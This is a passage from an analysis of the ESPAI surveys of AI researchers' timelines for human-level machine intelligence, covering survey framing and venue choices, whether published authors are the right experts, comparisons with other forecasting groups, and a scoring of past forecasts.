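However, the 2019 survey used a different definition. Its respondents forecast when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. ESPAI's definition requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An easier target should be reached sooner, so forecasts may have moved later even though the dates are nearly identical. For this reason, AI Impacts considers much of the 2019 data not directly comparable with its own.

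The people from 2016 got the original ESPAI definition. Eighty-four of them replied, and Zhang and colleagues could match 49 to their earlier answers. The forecast of those 49 moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the change is not statistically significant and doesn't show that researchers were becoming more skeptical, but it also gives no sign that individuals were moving toward earlier dates before 2019. People with Asian degrees made up 14% of those who replied and 29% of those who didn't, which probably makes both forecast dates later but should have less effect on the change between them.

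The 2019 survey therefore gives some evidence that opinion about HLMI really was fairly stable for the first few years, but it ended well before the drop. The best evidence on whether people changed their minds would come from a group who answered in both 2022 and 2023, and the group would not need to be large to reveal a shift of 13 years.

### Larger effects than the venues

Several other choices move the HLMI date much further than the added venues do:

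| Choice | Approximate effect on the 50% date |
|---|---|
| Adding four venues | 0.1 to 0.25 years |
| Recalculating the 2022 forecast | 1 year |
| Fixed-years instead of fixed-probabilities framing | 17 years |
| Pooling HLMI with FAOL and using medians | 26 years |
| Asking about FAOL instead of HLMI | 69 years |

According to a footnote in the preprint, AI Impacts first reported the date from the 2022 survey as 2059, then got 2060 after small changes to its code and data cleaning. That change is larger than the best estimate of the effect of adding the new venues.

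The framing effect is much more serious. In 2023, people who got the fixed-probabilities framing put HLMI 17 years away, while those who got the fixed-years framing put it 34 years away. Since AI Impacts assigned the framings at random and in equal numbers, this should affect every round alike and leave the trend intact. But the headline figure of 24 years combines two quite different answers.

The effect of question order is harder to rule out. AI Impacts notes that it made "some changes to the order and flow of the questions" in 2023. Everyone in that round got the new order, so comparing venues can't reveal its effect. The changes may well have been harmless, but respondents who give dates 17 years apart depending on how a question is asked could also be sensitive to what comes before it. On this evidence, there is at least as much reason to suspect the questionnaire as the list of venues.

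The forecast depends heavily on how the answers are analyzed. Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 answers gives a 50% chance of full automation by 2073, compared with 2047 in the published HLMI forecast. His date is later mainly because he treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question, weighted equally, and takes the median of respondents' curves instead of the mean. Replacing the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass exactly through each person's three answers hardly changes the result.

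Neither of the two main changes, pooling the questions and using the median, is obviously right. Adamczewski has moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement and "very low" confidence in the median, which he chose because it gives the same result whether he combines years or probabilities. Pooling seems reasonable if the two descriptions mean the same thing, but it produces a date that few respondents to either question would recognize as their own forecast. He would prefer to report a range instead of a single date, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

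Adamczewski applied the newer method only to the 2023 data, so his 2073 doesn't show that the forecast rose after 2022. Comparing it with the 2060 published for 2022 would mix two methods. The same problem could arise in later rounds, because AI Impacts plans to use his code for them. The code can also reproduce the older method, and a forecast from a survey in 2024 or later is comparable with 2047 only if it comes from that method.

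## Are published authors the right experts to ask about AGI?

Even if everyone answered and the list of venues never changed, people who publish AI papers might have no special insight into when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is a loose term for AI that can do roughly everything people can, and ESPAI's HLMI is one of its stricter definitions. Defenders of the venue rule like it because anyone can repeat it. Some critics think it lets in too many people who know little about the question, while others object that it leaves out staff at the leading AI companies, who they think know the most.

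### A rule anyone can repeat

The best reason to use a list of venues is that it fixes who counts as an expert before anyone answers, and that choice can strongly affect the result. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, Karger and colleagues asked several groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38% among superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events), 3% among AI experts, and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk. A surveyor free to pick among these groups could change the result more than tenfold and still truthfully call everyone an expert.

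The rule also suits one of the survey's purposes well. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace says people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. A broad sample of working researchers can test that assumption whether or not they are good at forecasting. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* similarly says the value of its survey respondents' views lay "not in their predictive power" but in what they revealed about how people close to the technology see its risks.

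Grace defends the date forecasts more modestly. Policymakers act on guesses about the future whether they admit it or not, and she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is deciding. That seems right, but it is a low standard, and it doesn't settle whether some other group would guess better.

### Students, specialists and forecasting skill

The complaint that the rule is too broad is reasonable. A student who helped with one paper on medical imaging may never have thought about HLMI. Senior researchers know how to make AI systems work, but predicting how fast the field will move is a different skill. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting" and may know little about the non-technical influences on progress.

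If inexperience distorted the forecast, junior and senior respondents should disagree. Grace and colleagues found no significant difference in HLMI dates by citation count or time in the field, but the groups they compared had only 36 to 65 people each. If their answers varied as much as those in the comparison between rounds, the margin of error would be about 14 years, so the study could have missed a gap between students and professors as large as the whole drop from 2060 to 2047. The evidence on risk is better because about 2,700 people gave a probability for extremely bad outcomes. Seniority had little effect on their answers.

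Grace and colleagues also provide a useful check on narrow specialists' forecasts. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it, then projected that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years, against 24 years for HLMI, so specialists' forecasts for AI as a whole aren't very different from what progress in their own areas suggests. If anything, the two numbers are too close, because HLMI requires human-level performance in even the slowest area.

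Published authors are probably weakest at forecasting. Their predicted dates shift by decades depending on how the question is asked. A good forecaster should be more consistent, but it isn't clear that anyone has the relevant skill. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that researchers lack even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes once AI systems design better AI systems, which in turn design better ones.

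### People inside the companies

Only staff at the leading AI companies can see what their unreleased models do, and that advantage may grow. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 17 expected companies or governments to keep more of the systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If they are right, authors elsewhere will be forecasting from increasingly old evidence.

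In the interviews, academics were also more skeptical than company researchers that automated AI research would lead to explosive growth. It is hard to tell how far this holds beyond the people interviewed. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, a participation rate of about 14%, similar to ESPAI's. They found seven through papers on the subject, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional connections and recommendations from earlier interviewees. Recruiting from a list of publication venues avoids this last kind of spread through personal networks.

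The academic group also had only nine people, five of them doctoral students, while the eleven current or former employees of leading AI companies were all research scientists. Some of the divide could therefore come from seniority. ESPAI's respondents, who are mostly academics, did not dismiss the idea either. Grace and colleagues asked them about the argument that AI doing nearly all research and development would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct.

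Some people at AI companies expect very fast progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support work on tools for slowing automated AI research if necessary. The statement says the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", but the signatories gave no dates of their own.

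Inviting such people to ESPAI might not change its headline much. Suppose all 1,171 signatories had joined the 2,778 respondents of 2023, making up 30% of the new total, and gave HLMI an 80% chance by 2040. A straight line between the published 10% for 2027 and 50% for 2047 puts the authors' own forecast for 2040 at about 36%. The combined chance by 2040 would then be

0.30 × 80% + 0.70 × 36% ≈ 49%

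and the headline year would move from 2047 to about 2040. If only 15% of the signatories answered, as with the authors, they would make up 6% of the sample and move the date by a year or so. So anyone who thinks company researchers know best should want their forecasts reported separately or given extra weight. Giving them extra weight would bring back the surveyor's judgment, and these researchers also have a financial interest in the success of the technology.

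### Dates for different events

Other groups often give earlier dates than ESPAI's authors, but they are usually forecasting something else.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a forecasting survey open to anyone. In the previous year's survey, the median forecast for human-level machine intelligence was 2030. That term is almost the same as ESPAI's, but its definition covers only cognitive tasks and leaves out cost, so a machine could qualify even if it couldn't wire a house and wasn't cheaper than the people it replaced. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. By their definition, this milestone is reached roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones.

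| Who gave the forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI authors, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| ESPAI authors, 2023 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2116 |
| AI Futures Project survey participants | AI is better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers are worth more to a company than the best human ones | 2027 |

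The forecasts also come from different years, and the differences between groups look much smaller among forecasts made around the same time. Grace and colleagues note that in 2023 the median date for AGI was 2039 on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, and 2043 in a group of experienced forecasters called Samotsvety. Those dates are only eight and four years earlier than the published authors' 2047, and different definitions may explain part of that gap. By 2025 the Metaculus date had moved to 2031.

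The Forecasting Research Institute defines experts more broadly than AI Impacts does. Its panel, LEAP, answers monthly surveys and includes economists and technologists as well as computer scientists, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute also surveys the general public. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer. The same straight line puts the chance ESPAI respondents gave to HLMI by 2030 at about 16%. A lower figure makes sense because HLMI is harder to reach, so the two groups may not disagree much. However, a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* argued that the post seriously misreported the answers about these scenarios.

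LEAP and ESPAI are easier to compare on one milestone they share, AI solving a Millennium Prize problem. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of LEAP's experts put the chance of AI solving one by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. The median was presumably near 50%. The published authors ESPAI surveyed in 2024 gave a median date of about 2054. Because the two surveys asked about nearly the same target, the gap of a decade or more probably reflects who answered, and perhaps the months of progress between the surveys.

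Question wording matters just as much for opinions about policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In ESPAI's 2023 round, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said that faster progress would. Researchers may have become more worried in three years, but the newer question was about the most advanced systems, while ESPAI's was about AI progress in general. The two results also can't establish a trend without comparable samples and response rates.

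### How the forecasts have fared

By late 2026, some of what the surveyed authors had forecast had happened. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues asked about 39 tasks, and respondents thought 33 of them were more likely than not to be feasible within ten years. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

One of those 33 milestones was for AI to fine-tune an open-source language model autonomously, which means giving an existing model further training without human help. Survey respondents gave this at least a 50% chance by 2028. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes an experiment in which ten AI agents each had six days to improve the same base model through further training, choosing for themselves which versions to submit. The milestone was therefore feasible by October 2026 at the latest. The forecast was reasonably good, since an event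 with an even chance of happening by 2028 will often happen a couple of years sooner.

The forecast for mathematics was much worse. Solving a Millennium Prize problem was one of the six tasks that respondents in 2023 put more than ten years away, and the median forecast in the following round was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in September 2026, nearly three decades before that date. By the survey's definition, the task may have become feasible in 2025, less than a year after the later round's respondents answered.

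Both examples come from work done on a computer, where AI has advanced quickly. A fair score would cover all 39 tasks, including folding laundry and installing wiring. If the authors' dates were well calibrated, AI would become able to do about half of the tasks before their 50% years and the rest after.

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) has done the broadest scoring of AI forecasts so far, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He compares about 18 months of progress with forecasts by experts, superforecasters, the public, company leaders and himself. Only the mathematics forecast comes from ESPAI, from its 2024 round. Much of the rest comes from LEAP, on which Todd is a panelist, so his verdict on "experts" is mostly about a different group from the published authors ESPAI surveys.

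| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem | about 2054 (ESPAI authors) | OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | over that by July 2026 |

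Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic: what they said would happen in six months tended to take between six and eighteen. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

This weakens the case for surveying skilled forecasters instead of AI researchers, because the people with the best general record did worst. It also weakens critics' suspicion that ESPAI's dates are too early because worried researchers are more likely to answer. The HLMI forecast can't be checked yet, and a large error about mathematics doesn't mean that robots will be able to rewire houses decades earlier than forecast, but on this evidence 2047 looks more likely to be too late than too early.

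Following the most advanced systems closely seems to have helped forecasters. The AI Futures Project found that participants in its survey, who had expected human-level AI by 2030, were about right on benchmark scores for 2025, though they underestimated revenue. Even such specialists have been surprised since. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast dates earlier after the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Before that, the most bullish of them had given a superhuman AI researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

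Todd's record is weaker evidence for company insiders than the number of missed forecasts suggests, because most of the misses have the same cause. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. It did, so everyone who leaned toward early dates looked good. If progress had fallen back to the older trend, the superforecasters might well have been the most accurate and the company leaders the least.
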